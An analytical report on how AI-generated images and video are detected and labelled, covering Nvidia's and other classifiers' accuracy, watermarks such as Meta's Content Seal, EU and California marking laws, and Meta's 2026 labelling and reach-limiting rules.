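Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector is a recent classifier for newsrooms, broadcasters and content moderators. It combines two general-purpose vision models and gives each frame a score from 0 (real) to 1 (synthetic). The public can try a demonstration with videos of up to 100 MB, but Nvidia limits the downloadable version to members of a private access programme. Other companies are building it into products for news organisations and streaming services.

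Nvidia's published accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), the technical description of the first version, reports 85.64% accuracy on 4,000 videos. Broadcast's *The Synthetic Video Detector NVIDIA NIM microservice* gives up to 92% on uncompressed video, 87% at 15% compression and 82% at 50%. On these figures, 50% compression more than doubles the error rate. In September, Nvidia (2026) reported that accuracy had reached 99.3% for videos generated from text and 97.7% for videos generated from a still image.

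The September figures suggest a large improvement, but Nvidia does not describe the videos it used or give a separate false-positive rate. If the figures count only AI-generated videos, they do not show how often the detector flags genuine footage.

The earlier figure of 85.64% is also difficult to interpret, because Nvidia does not give the mix of real and synthetic videos among the 4,000 behind it. One of Nvidia's other test sets had 300 real and 1,400 synthetic videos per generator. With that mix, a program that called every video synthetic would be right 82% of the time. If the mix was similar for the 4,000 videos, the detector did only slightly better than such a program. If the mix was even, 85.64% is much more impressive.

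Nvidia deliberately biased the detector towards false positives "to prioritize safety". This makes sense for a moderator who wants to send suspicious videos to a person for review, but it is riskier for a newsroom that might reject genuine footage of an important event. If 1 in 100 submitted videos is AI-generated and the detector catches nearly all of those, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about half of the flagged videos are genuine.

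It is also unclear how well the detector handles generators outside its training data. For the first version, Nvidia took its synthetic training videos from four generators: Pyramid Flow, Open-Sora Plan, Allegro and its own cosmos-predict1. The synthetic test videos came from the same four, so the test could not measure accuracy on unfamiliar generators. EBU Spotlight got mixed results with the demonstration, which is a reason for caution, but it gives no counts.

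A watermark has an advantage with new generators because it works from the first day if the company adds it. Google introduced the video generator Gemini Omni in May 2026, and Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) explains that its videos contain SynthID and that people can check them in Gemini, Chrome and Search. A classifier's developers may first have to collect examples from a new generator and retrain the model. Siwei Lyu, the image-forensics researcher who commented on Meta's tool, told Columbia Journalism Review that the quality of AI media improves as detection improves, and that detection models need constant updates.

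For images, Ali's test of pictures posted on X better shows how classifiers perform on an unfamiliar generator, because the three open classifiers predate GPT-Image-2. Hive's commercial classifier could apparently already recognise that generator's images. The next table shows, based on Ali's error rates, what each result would mean for a picture that had a 50% chance of being AI-generated before the check.

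| Classifier | Chance that AI made the picture after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Community Forensics | at least 84% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned SigLIP2 | 82% | 16% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined | 88% | 19% |
| Hive Moderation | at least 98% | 14% |

Community Forensics and Hive wrongly flagged none of the 200 photographs, but their true false-positive rates could still be as high as 1.8%, and the "at least" figures allow for this. The calculation also assumes that the AI pictures resemble those in Ali's sample, which came from a single generator. Results for other generators could be much better or worse.

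With that caution, a negative result from three of the four classifiers is far more informative about whether any AI generator made a picture than one from Meta's tool. In the example where Meta AI had made a fifth of the AI pictures, a negative result from Meta's tool still left a 47.6% chance that the picture was AI-made. The fourth classifier, Community Forensics, missed so many AI pictures that its negative results were almost as uninformative. A user who sees only the words "no AI detected" can't tell these cases apart, so a classifier's error rates on recent generators matter as much as its result.

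An "AI-generated" result from a fine-tuned SigLIP2 classifier would be wrong almost one time in five, even if half the pictures checked were real. A well-designed watermark detector can have a false-positive rate near one in a million. If SynthID Detector or Meta's tool finds a watermark in a picture that a classifier labels as real, the watermark is usually better evidence that a company's AI tool processed the picture. Most of the picture may still be a real photograph, because even a small AI edit can add the watermark.

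## Laws that require marking and detection tools

The European Union and California both require companies to mark what their AI generators produce and to make the marks detectable. Neither requires a company to recognise other companies' output, so Meta can comply with a tool that checks only for its own. California also has rules for large platforms, which will apply to Facebook and Instagram from January 2027.

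### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Under Article 50(2), providers must put a mark that software can read in synthetic images, video, audio and text, and must make it possible to detect that AI generated or manipulated them. The mark can be invisible. Exceptions include AI that only assists with standard editing.

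Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes by the time someone first sees or hears them. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated media that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. For an obviously artistic or satirical work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers.

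The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) refers to clear labelling only "in key cases", such as deepfakes. Some press coverage gave the impression that all AI content now needs a clear label. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice' to help label content* (2026), for example, reported that providers and deployers would have to clearly "indicate content generated by AI", which confuses the marking duty with the labelling duty.

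If an advertising agency uses Muse Image to draw a cartoon dragon, Meta must mark the file, but the agency does not have to label it. If the agency makes a realistic picture of a politician at an event that never happened, Meta must still mark the file, and the agency must tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated. Content Seal does not meet the agency's requirement because viewers cannot see it.

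Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with one delay. In June, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that gave generators already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to meet the marking duty. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) says this was the package's only extension under Article 50, so the deepfake duty was not delayed. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that newer generators had to meet the marking duty from 2 August.

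Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July, but it is unclear whether the model was available in the EU before August and so qualified for the extra four months. Both the August deadline and the extended one have now passed, so Meta must mark new pictures either way. Content already in circulation before 2 August does not need a mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible. Article 50 therefore does not require Meta to make its tool recognise pictures from its older generators that people shared before then.

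### The EU's code of practice

Article 50(2) requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out more specific measures for meeting these requirements. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. But for companies that sign it, the European Commission plans to focus enforcement on whether they follow it.

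Meta signed the section for providers, according to a list the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. It did not sign the section on labelling deepfakes, which applies to deployers. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*, Meta had refused a year earlier to sign a different EU code, for general-purpose AI models.

As a signatory, Meta has committed to:

- mark images, video and audio with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark;
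- provide a free detector for both marks, open to the general public if the public may see the content;
- give regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations unlimited checks;
- tell users whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another method, where feasible;
- provide a signed copy of the result on request, with a hash of the file and a timestamp;
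- delete uploaded files immediately after checking them.

The code requires two marks because its drafters concluded that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. A company may use one if it can prove that the result is at least as good. Classifiers are an optional addition because the drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet those requirements.

Signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this with a standard interface that lets one checker send files to others, a publicly readable "signpost" in each file that identifies the right detector, a shared detector, or another method that works comparably well. If every Muse Image picture carried a signpost, for example, another company's checker could direct users to Meta's tool.

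### The California AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 rewrote parts of the law on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The table is based on Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) and the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

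| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with more than one million monthly visitors or users | Any provider of a generator that the public can access in California |
| Free public detection tool | Required | Required, but may be another company's |
| Hidden disclosure | Required | Required, and must also state whether AI created or altered the content |
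| Visible disclosure | Providers must offer users the option | No requirement |

The detection tool must let people check whether the provider's generator created or altered an image, video or audio file. It must accept uploads and web addresses, show any standard-format information it finds about the file's origin, and let people use it through other software without visiting the provider's website. SB 1000 renamed the tool a "disclosure verification tool", which better describes a program that looks for marks.

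The hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the generator's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the generator created or altered the content. A short watermark can't hold all of this, since a 256-bit message like Pixel Seal's holds only about 32 characters of ordinary text. But the law allows the disclosure to link to a permanent web page, so a watermark could carry an identifier that leads to the full record. The provider could also put the details in signed metadata, but a screenshot would not preserve them.

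The change to visible disclosures was controversial. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), which analyses a June draft, sets out both sides. Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the most accessible way for people to recognise AI content. TechNet, a technology industry group, called the visible labelling requirements "unfeasible". That is hard to accept for pictures, since earlier versions of Meta AI stamped a logo on them. Becker's concern is more persuasive, but hidden marks have a similar problem, because people can take a negative detection result to mean that content is authentic.

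From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in the files they distribute. They must show users whether any is available and which generator or camera made the file, and let them inspect the details. Where feasible, they must also avoid knowingly removing the data. These rules cover only data that follows widely adopted standards, such as C2PA Content Credentials. Facebook and Instagram would therefore have to read and preserve Content Credentials, but other platforms would not have to look for a proprietary watermark like Content Seal.

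From 2028, makers of new camera devices must embed hidden information about the device by default, where feasible. This could apply to Meta's smart glasses.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one continuous violation would cost about $1.8 million a year, which is very little for Meta. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 50, which for Meta would be billions of dollars, so the EU rules give it a much stronger financial reason to comply.

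### How Meta's tool compares with these duties

The table compares the main requirements with what Meta has disclosed and others have reported about its tool. "EU code" means a commitment Meta accepted by signing the code.

| Requirement | Source | Meta's tool in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free public checker | EU code, California | Appears to comply |
| Images, video and audio | EU code, California | Accepts all three, but it is unclear which Meta video and audio carry a mark |
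| Uploads and web addresses | California | Appears to comply |
| Use from other software | California | No such access reported |
| Unlimited checks for news media and researchers | EU code | Has a daily limit; no exemption reported |
| Signed metadata as well as a watermark | EU code | Unclear whether Muse Image adds it |
| Whether AI created or altered the file | California | Same positive result reported for both |
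| Detection after ordinary edits | EU code, California | Doubtful for heavily cropped pictures |

The daily limit may be legal in California, where providers can set reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse or protect their systems. The EU code also encourages limits as a security measure, except for news media, fact-checkers and the other groups with a right to unlimited checks. Meta may have a separate, unpublicised arrangement for these groups.

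Meta's use of a proprietary watermark is a more serious problem. The EU code requires signed metadata that follows established standards, and California requires the hidden disclosure to follow or be compatible with widely recognised industry standards. Engadget reported in July that Content Seal was not compatible with C2PA. If Muse Image files carry only Content Seal, Meta probably meets neither requirement. The simplest solution would be for Meta to add Content Credentials to the files and have the tool read them. The credentials could also record whether Muse Image created a picture or only altered it.

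It is hardest to judge whether Content Seal is robust enough. Bontcheva and colleagues list cropping, compression, screenshots, printing and scanning among the typical changes that marking and detection must withstand. But the code does not set a minimum detection rate or specify how much of a picture a crop may remove. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their systems against their own benchmarks and industry practice.

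Meta's tool missed 55% of the cropped pictures in the Reuters test, which is hard to reconcile with the code's list of typical changes. If Meta argued that no watermark can reliably survive such heavy cropping, Pixel Seal's results after a crop to half the area would weaken that defence, unless the Reuters crops were much tighter.

Meta could also point out that, under the code, all the marks on a file are assessed together, so metadata can compensate for a weaker watermark. This would help with a picture cropped in a program that preserves metadata, but not with a cropped screenshot.

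California's standard sounds stricter, but it also applies only as far as is technically feasible. The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A mark that an ordinary crop can destroy hardly meets that description. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that screenshots, compression and image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. Taken literally, the standard would rule out many current watermarks, so the law's effect will depend largely on how courts interpret "technically feasible".

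SB 1000's exception for "minor modifications", which include cropping, does not seem to excuse the tool's failures on cropped pictures, because it concerns changes made by the generator. If someone uses Muse Image only to crop a photograph, Meta does not have to mark the result. But if someone crops a picture that Muse Image generated, the tool must still let users assess whether Meta's generator created it.

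### Whether the laws prompted the new detectors

Meta has not given either law as its reason for releasing the tool. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's vice president of public policy for Europe, described it as a "research demo" and part of labelling efforts that Meta announced in February 2024.

The law is still a likely reason for the tool, since Meta released it shortly before California began to require one. By early September, Meta had also added video, audio and the option to paste a web address. California's law requires all three, though Meta might have added them anyway.

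For the other companies, a legal motive is inferred from timing. OpenAI and TikTok introduced their detectors in the months before or around the August deadline, and Mistral announced its own on 2 December, the last day of the EU's extension. One tool could largely serve both California and the EU. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Josh Becker, includes a statement in which the chairs of the EU working group on marking wrote that California's law had played "an instrumental role" in shaping their rules. Legal requirements are a weaker explanation for Nvidia's detector, because it is a classifier, which neither law requires.

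The August tests by Indicator and WITNESS showed that some companies had not released a detector despite the deadline. Some of these companies may not have been subject to California's law, which then applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users.

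## How Meta uses detection to label posts and limit their reach

Most people who see a suspicious picture on Facebook or Instagram will rely on Meta's label, if there is one, rather than upload the picture to Meta's identification tool. Meta decides which posts to label based on signals in the uploaded file and what the person posting it discloses. Since 2 December 2026, a post without a required label can also lose its recommendation eligibility, so Facebook and Instagram stop showing it to people who do not follow the account.

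### From upload to label

Meta's systems check images posted on Instagram for signals that they came from an AI tool. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a decision published in March 2026, these signals were metadata that many generators embed, and Meta could detect them automatically only in still images. Meta labeled a video or audio post only if the person posting it disclosed the use of AI or Meta's policy staff stepped in.

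If the metadata shows that AI created the picture, Instagram displays an "AI info" label on the post. If it shows only that AI modified the picture, the post has no label, and viewers have to open the options menu to learn about the edit, according to a Meta help page that predates the December rule. The table shows how this system treats four posts whose creators disclose nothing.

| Post | Signal Meta could read in March 2026 | Label |
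|---|---|---|
| Generated picture, original file | Metadata showing that AI created it | On the post |
| Real photograph edited with AI, original file | Metadata showing that AI modified it | In the options menu only |
| Screenshot of the generated picture | None | None |
| Generated video | None | None |

Pictures made with Meta's own tools may be an exception to the third row. According to the help page, Meta may label them automatically. The Content Seal watermark can survive a screenshot, so Meta could read it at upload even after the metadata is gone. Meta does not appear to have confirmed that its labelling system does this.

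The person posting can also add the label. Before December, Meta required people to add it to photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, including songs with AI-generated vocals and reels with a realistic AI voiceover, but not to images. So the person with the flooded town could post an unlabeled screenshot without breaking any disclosure rule.

Meta has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for altered media that could seriously deceive the public about an important matter. Only its in-house policy teams can apply them, and a person must review the post first. The teams can use evidence from outside the file, such as a forensic expert's conclusion or a fact-checker's report that cites a detection model.

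In March 2026, none of these labels caused Facebook or Instagram to demote a post or stop recommending it. People who tried to reshare a post with one of the high-risk labels might see a warning first, which could reduce the post's spread indirectly.

### "Made with AI" and the complaints about edited photographs

Meta once relied more on removing manipulated media. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden edited to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up, and the Oversight Board agreed that it broke no rule, because the policy covered only media altered with AI, and this clip was not. In February 2024, the Board recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). In *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, Čejková traces the same shift through earlier versions of Meta's rules,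 which gradually stopped mentioning the removal of AI-generated misinformation.

That month, Meta announced its own plan to use invisible watermarks and metadata to identify AI images and label them in several languages, according to WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*. The labels appeared in May 2024 and read "Made with AI".

The "Made with AI" wording soon caused trouble because Meta's systems put it on real photographs. Photo-editing programs add an AI signal to a file even when the photographer has used an AI feature for a small correction. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta submitted, acknowledges that this surprised many creators. Meta changed the label to "AI info", which covers both created and edited content.

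That wording was less accusatory but also less informative, since the same two words now described both retouched portraits and AI-generated ones. In September 2024, Meta announced that it would move the label to the options menu for real photographs edited with AI features in Lightroom or Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). The label is still there, according to the help page.

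This was a reasonable solution for photographers, but it has a drawback for viewers. A signal that AI modified a picture does not necessarily show how much of the picture changed. Someone could use AI to put a politician's face into a real photograph of a riot, and the only automatic disclosure might be in a menu that few people open.

### What Meta's label counts measure

Meta has published counts of labelled posts for 1 to 29 October 2024. The table gives the main figures, all of which Meta states as minimums. The last row is calculated from the two above it.

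| | Facebook | Instagram | Threads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled items with label views | 360 million | 330 million | 730,000 |
| Label views | 380 billion | 1 trillion | 150 million |
| Clicks and other actions on labels | 26 million | 60 million | 480,000 |
| Actions per 100,000 label views | about 7 | about 6 | about 320 |

Meta counts a view whenever an app displays the label, whether or not anyone notices it. On Facebook and Instagram, people clicked the label or interacted with it in another way about once in every 15,000 views. People can read "AI info" without clicking, so this rate does not show that they ignored the label, but they would click it to learn more about what it means.

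The counts cover ordinary posts, not advertisements, although a small part of the Facebook total comes from posts that users paid to promote. They exclude labelled items with no recorded views or actions and may miss some AI-edited content. They also date from two years before the current rules.

A more serious gap is that Meta does not estimate how many AI-generated posts had no label, so the 360 million labelled items on Facebook could be most of the AI content there or a small part of it. Meta also does not separate automatic labels from those that people added themselves, or estimate how many labels were wrong. The figures show that Meta labels a very large number of posts, but they are little evidence of how well it detects AI.

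They also do not show whether labels change what viewers believe. The Oversight Board argues that a label on a deceptive war video would help people who want accurate information, and that unlabelled manipulated media can erode trust in other posts. Both claims are plausible, but the Board cites no measurement of either effect. Meta could test them by showing the same posts with and without labels to randomly chosen groups, then asking what each group believed. Meta is not known to have published such an experiment.

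### The Oversight Board's decision of March 2026

The Board's March decision concerns an AI-generated video of ruined buildings. A Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted it on 15 June 2025, two days into the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, with text presenting it as live from the Israeli city of Haifa. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views.

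Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. A misinformation classifier, which is different from an AI detector, sent it to independent fact-checkers on the day it appeared. The fact-checkers never reviewed it, which was common because Meta flags more posts than they can handle. Agence France-Presse, a news agency that also fact-checks for Meta, had identified a very similar TikTok video as AI-generated.

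One of the users appealed to the Board, which took the case in November 2025. Meta explained in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that it had left the video up because it removes misinformation only in narrower circumstances, such as when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. Its policy teams considered a high-risk label only after the Board had selected the case, and decided that too much time had passed for one to be useful. The Board's questions also led Meta to investigate the page. Meta disabled the accounts of three administrators for breaking other rules, which removed both the page and the video.

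On 10 March 2026, the Board ruled that Meta did not have to remove the video but should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. It criticised Meta's system for depending so heavily on self-disclosure and occasional staff review, since a page posing as a news outlet would not reveal its deception. Some members argued that Meta should also demote posts with high-risk labels or remove them from recommendations.

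The Board also criticised how Meta treats output from its own generators. It was concerned by outside reports that only some of the images and videos from Meta's AI tools carried C2PA Content Credentials, which are signed metadata, and received proper labels. The decision contains no finding about how consistently Meta added invisible watermarks, although it recommends that Meta add them.

Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations, within 60 days. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Khaled Mansour, describes Meta's 8 May response. Mansour is a co-chair of the Board, so he is not a neutral observer. The table shows his account alongside the seven recommendations.

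| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Write a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Act on dangerous misinformation in crises without waiting for outside partners | Already covered by existing work, according to Meta |
| Show Content Credentials clearly to users wherever they are available | Partly implemented |
| Invest in stronger detection tools for images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
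| Add provenance information and invisible watermarks to Meta AI output | Partly implemented |
| Apply high-risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI content | Assessing feasibility |

Mansour called partial implementation "not good enough" and noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years. On the day of the decision, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS had warned that Meta's response would determine whether the ruling had any real effect.

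The Board didn't ask for a public detector in any of its seven recommendations. It wanted stronger detection tools to improve labelling and help Meta's escalation teams. The recommendation on Content Credentials comes closest to a public detector, because the Board wanted users to see provenance information that might otherwise stay inside Meta's systems. But Meta could do that with a label or menu in its apps, without a page where people upload files.

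The decision is therefore unlikely to have prompted the "AI Detector" menu entry, which TestingCatalog reported only five days later, and there is no evidence that it did. The Board's recommendation on watermarks more plausibly explains Content Seal, which Meta launched four months after the decision. But Meta had been developing watermarks for years, so the decision may have affected the timing of Content Seal more than the idea for it.

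The Board returned to the subject on 17 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, it told Meta to take down two Facebook deepfakes, one of a local councillor in Scotland and the other of a Muslim campaigner, and issued nine further recommendations. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, reports that the Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritise user reports of AI content.

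In the campaigner's case, someone altered a news interview with her so that she appeared to announce a new official health role and give diet advice while eating junk food. According to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company first left the video up because its harassment policy did not cover inventing a person's actions. A label could have told viewers that the footage was synthetic, but the video would still have ridiculed her, which labels are not designed to prevent. Meta agreed to comply with the removal order within seven days.

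### The new rules of 2026

Meta's rules changed in three steps, from an optional label for accounts to a penalty for individual posts.

Meta began in May, when Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label for accounts that regularly use AI tools. Creators could turn it on themselves, and it then appeared on their profile and posts, according to Social Media Today. Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label is a step* argued that an optional label would not deal with accounts that earn money by misleading people. It also raised questions about what "regularly" meant and how much AI a post had to contain. Those questions mattered less while the label was voluntary and, as Instagram promised, did not affect recommendations.

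On 31 August, Instagram began limiting the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person unless they are labelled. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that these profiles had to add a new "AI-generated profile" label or become "non-recommendable", which could also reduce their income. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves did not need the label. Bell (2026) points out in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* that the rule did not cover other "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI content made in bulk. An account that posted only fake disaster footage could therefore avoid the rule if its public face was not an AI-generated person.

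The 2 December rule closed much of that gap by applying to individual posts on both Instagram and Facebook. It covers realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, and took effect immediately, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). The main addition is photorealistic still images, so the picture of the flooded town now needs a label.

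AI content needs a label if viewers could reasonably mistake it for a real image, video or recording. Clearly stylised work and posts with only minimal AI edits are exempt. A cartoon of the flood would not need a label, nor would a real photograph of it with a small AI correction.

Meta applies the rule in several stages:

1. If its systems detect signs of AI before publication, the creator may receive a notice and a chance to add the label.
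2. If Meta detects realistic AI content in a post without a required label, it can remove the post from recommendations and notify the creator. On Instagram, this covers Explore, suggested reels and recommended posts in the feed. The post may then reach only existing followers.
3. The creator can restore the post's eligibility by disclosing the use of AI, or ask for a review if Meta has made a mistake.
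4. If an account repeatedly fails to label such posts, Meta can restrict recommendations for the whole profile or Page.

Adding the label does not reduce a post's reach. Meta penalises creators who don't disclose AI, but it still recommends realistic AI content if the creator labels it. According to Gamble in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*, Snapchat is stricter and no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short public videos.

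Facebook also renamed its own account label to "AI-generated Page". Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook will limit the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person but lack this label, in line with Instagram's August rule.

The new penalties are much clearer than the old ones. In March, Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalised undisclosed AI content only after repeated failures to disclose and a review by its policy staff. Now a single post can lose reach, and creators know how to restore it. But the announcement, as reported, does not specify how many violations lead to an account-wide restriction or how long one lasts, although the Board had asked for the criteria and duration of penalties.

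It is also unclear how the rule treats pictures that Meta labels automatically. Hutchinson writes that a post can lose reach if Meta detects AI in it and the creator has not labelled it. On that reading, a picture could carry Meta's automatic "AI info" label and still count as undisclosed. If the aim is to inform viewers, an automatic label should be enough, at least when the creator has not tried to hide the use of AI.

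### The cost of detection errors

A false positive puts an unwanted label on someone's photograph, and since December it can also keep the photograph from reaching anyone who does not already follow the account. Instagram acknowledged in its announcement that "our systems may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives.

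How many more posts the new rule affects depends on how Meta detects AI, which it has not disclosed. Checking metadata in still images would not be enough, because the rule also covers video and audio. Meta may have extended its metadata checks to those formats, started to read watermarks, or added classifiers.

Suppose people post one million realistic pictures without a label, and 50,000 of them are AI-generated. The table compares two ways of finding the AI pictures. The first uses metadata and watermarks, which together are assumed to identify 30% of the AI pictures and wrongly flag one in a million genuine ones. The second uses a classifier, which is assumed to identify 84%, as Hive's did in Ali's test on pictures from X, and to wrongly flag 1% of genuine pictures, a rate that Ali's results don't rule out.

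| Method | AI pictures restricted | AI pictures missed | Genuine pictures restricted | Genuine share of restricted pictures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Metadata and watermarks | 15,000 | 35,000 | about 1 | less than 0.01% |
| Classifier | 42,000 | 8,000 | 9,500 | 18% |

The classifier misses far fewer AI pictures, but nearly one in five of the pictures it restricts is genuine. The account-level penalty makes this worse for people who post often. At a 1% error rate, a photographer who posts 300 genuine pictures a year would expect about three wrongful restrictions, and Meta might treat those as repeated failures to disclose unless they are overturned on review. Meta could reduce this risk by only sending the creator a notice when a classifier flags a picture, and restricting posts only when it has stronger evidence.

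Metadata and watermarks can correctly indicate that AI was used even when it changed very little, a problem photographers already know from the "Made with AI" label. The December rule exempts minimal edits, but Meta's check for Content Seal gives the same result for a lightly edited holiday photograph as for a scene invented by AI. If Meta's enforcement systems used that result alone, they could restrict the photograph by mistake.

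The two ways of regaining reach also give photographers a reason to mislabel real pictures. A photographer whose picture is wrongly restricted can ask for a review and wait, or falsely declare that AI made it. The false declaration may well be quicker, and the AI label doesn't reduce reach. Some people will probably choose it, especially for news pictures that lose their value within hours. Viewers would then see an AI label on a genuine photograph.

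Deceptive posts that the detector misses keep their full reach. Meta has said that it cannot label every piece of AI-generated content and that it will keep improving its systems, according to EconoTimes. The rule may also make missed posts more convincing. Senator Becker's objection to visible labels in California applies here, since people may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

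The Haifa video had 700,000 views, more than four times the page's 161,000 followers, so most of the views probably came from people who didn't follow the page. Removing the video from recommendations under the December rule could have prevented many of those views, although followers could still have watched and reshared it. But Meta would first have had to know that AI made the video. The people behind the page had strong reasons not to disclose this, and in March Meta's systems could not automatically detect whether any video was made with AI.

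If Meta had detected the video, the person who posted it could have restored its reach by adding the ordinary AI label. The rule does not require Meta to consider whether a post misleads people about a war. Some Board members had wanted Meta to demote posts for that kind of deception, but Meta demotes them for missing disclosure instead. This means Meta does not have to judge what is true, and it leaves deceptive posts to high-risk labels and fact-checks. Both depend on reviewers, who did not reach the Haifa video in time.

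Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, also questions whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, pointing to the AI-generated veterans and faith healers that already fill its platforms. Futurism, the publication she writes for, had also found that Meta repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Users could see that these videos were harmful, so the failure to remove them does not measure how well Meta detects AI, but it does suggest that detection alone is not enough. She also cites a Guardian report in which Meta staff called the company's move towards automated moderation a "mess", a description that Meta disputed.

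The rule was three days old on 5 December, too recent for figures on how well it works. Meta could make it easier to judge by publishing how many posts it restricts, how many creators request a review and how many of those reviews succeed. The number of successful reviews would still understate the false positives, because it would leave out creators who labelled a genuine picture as AI to get its reach back.
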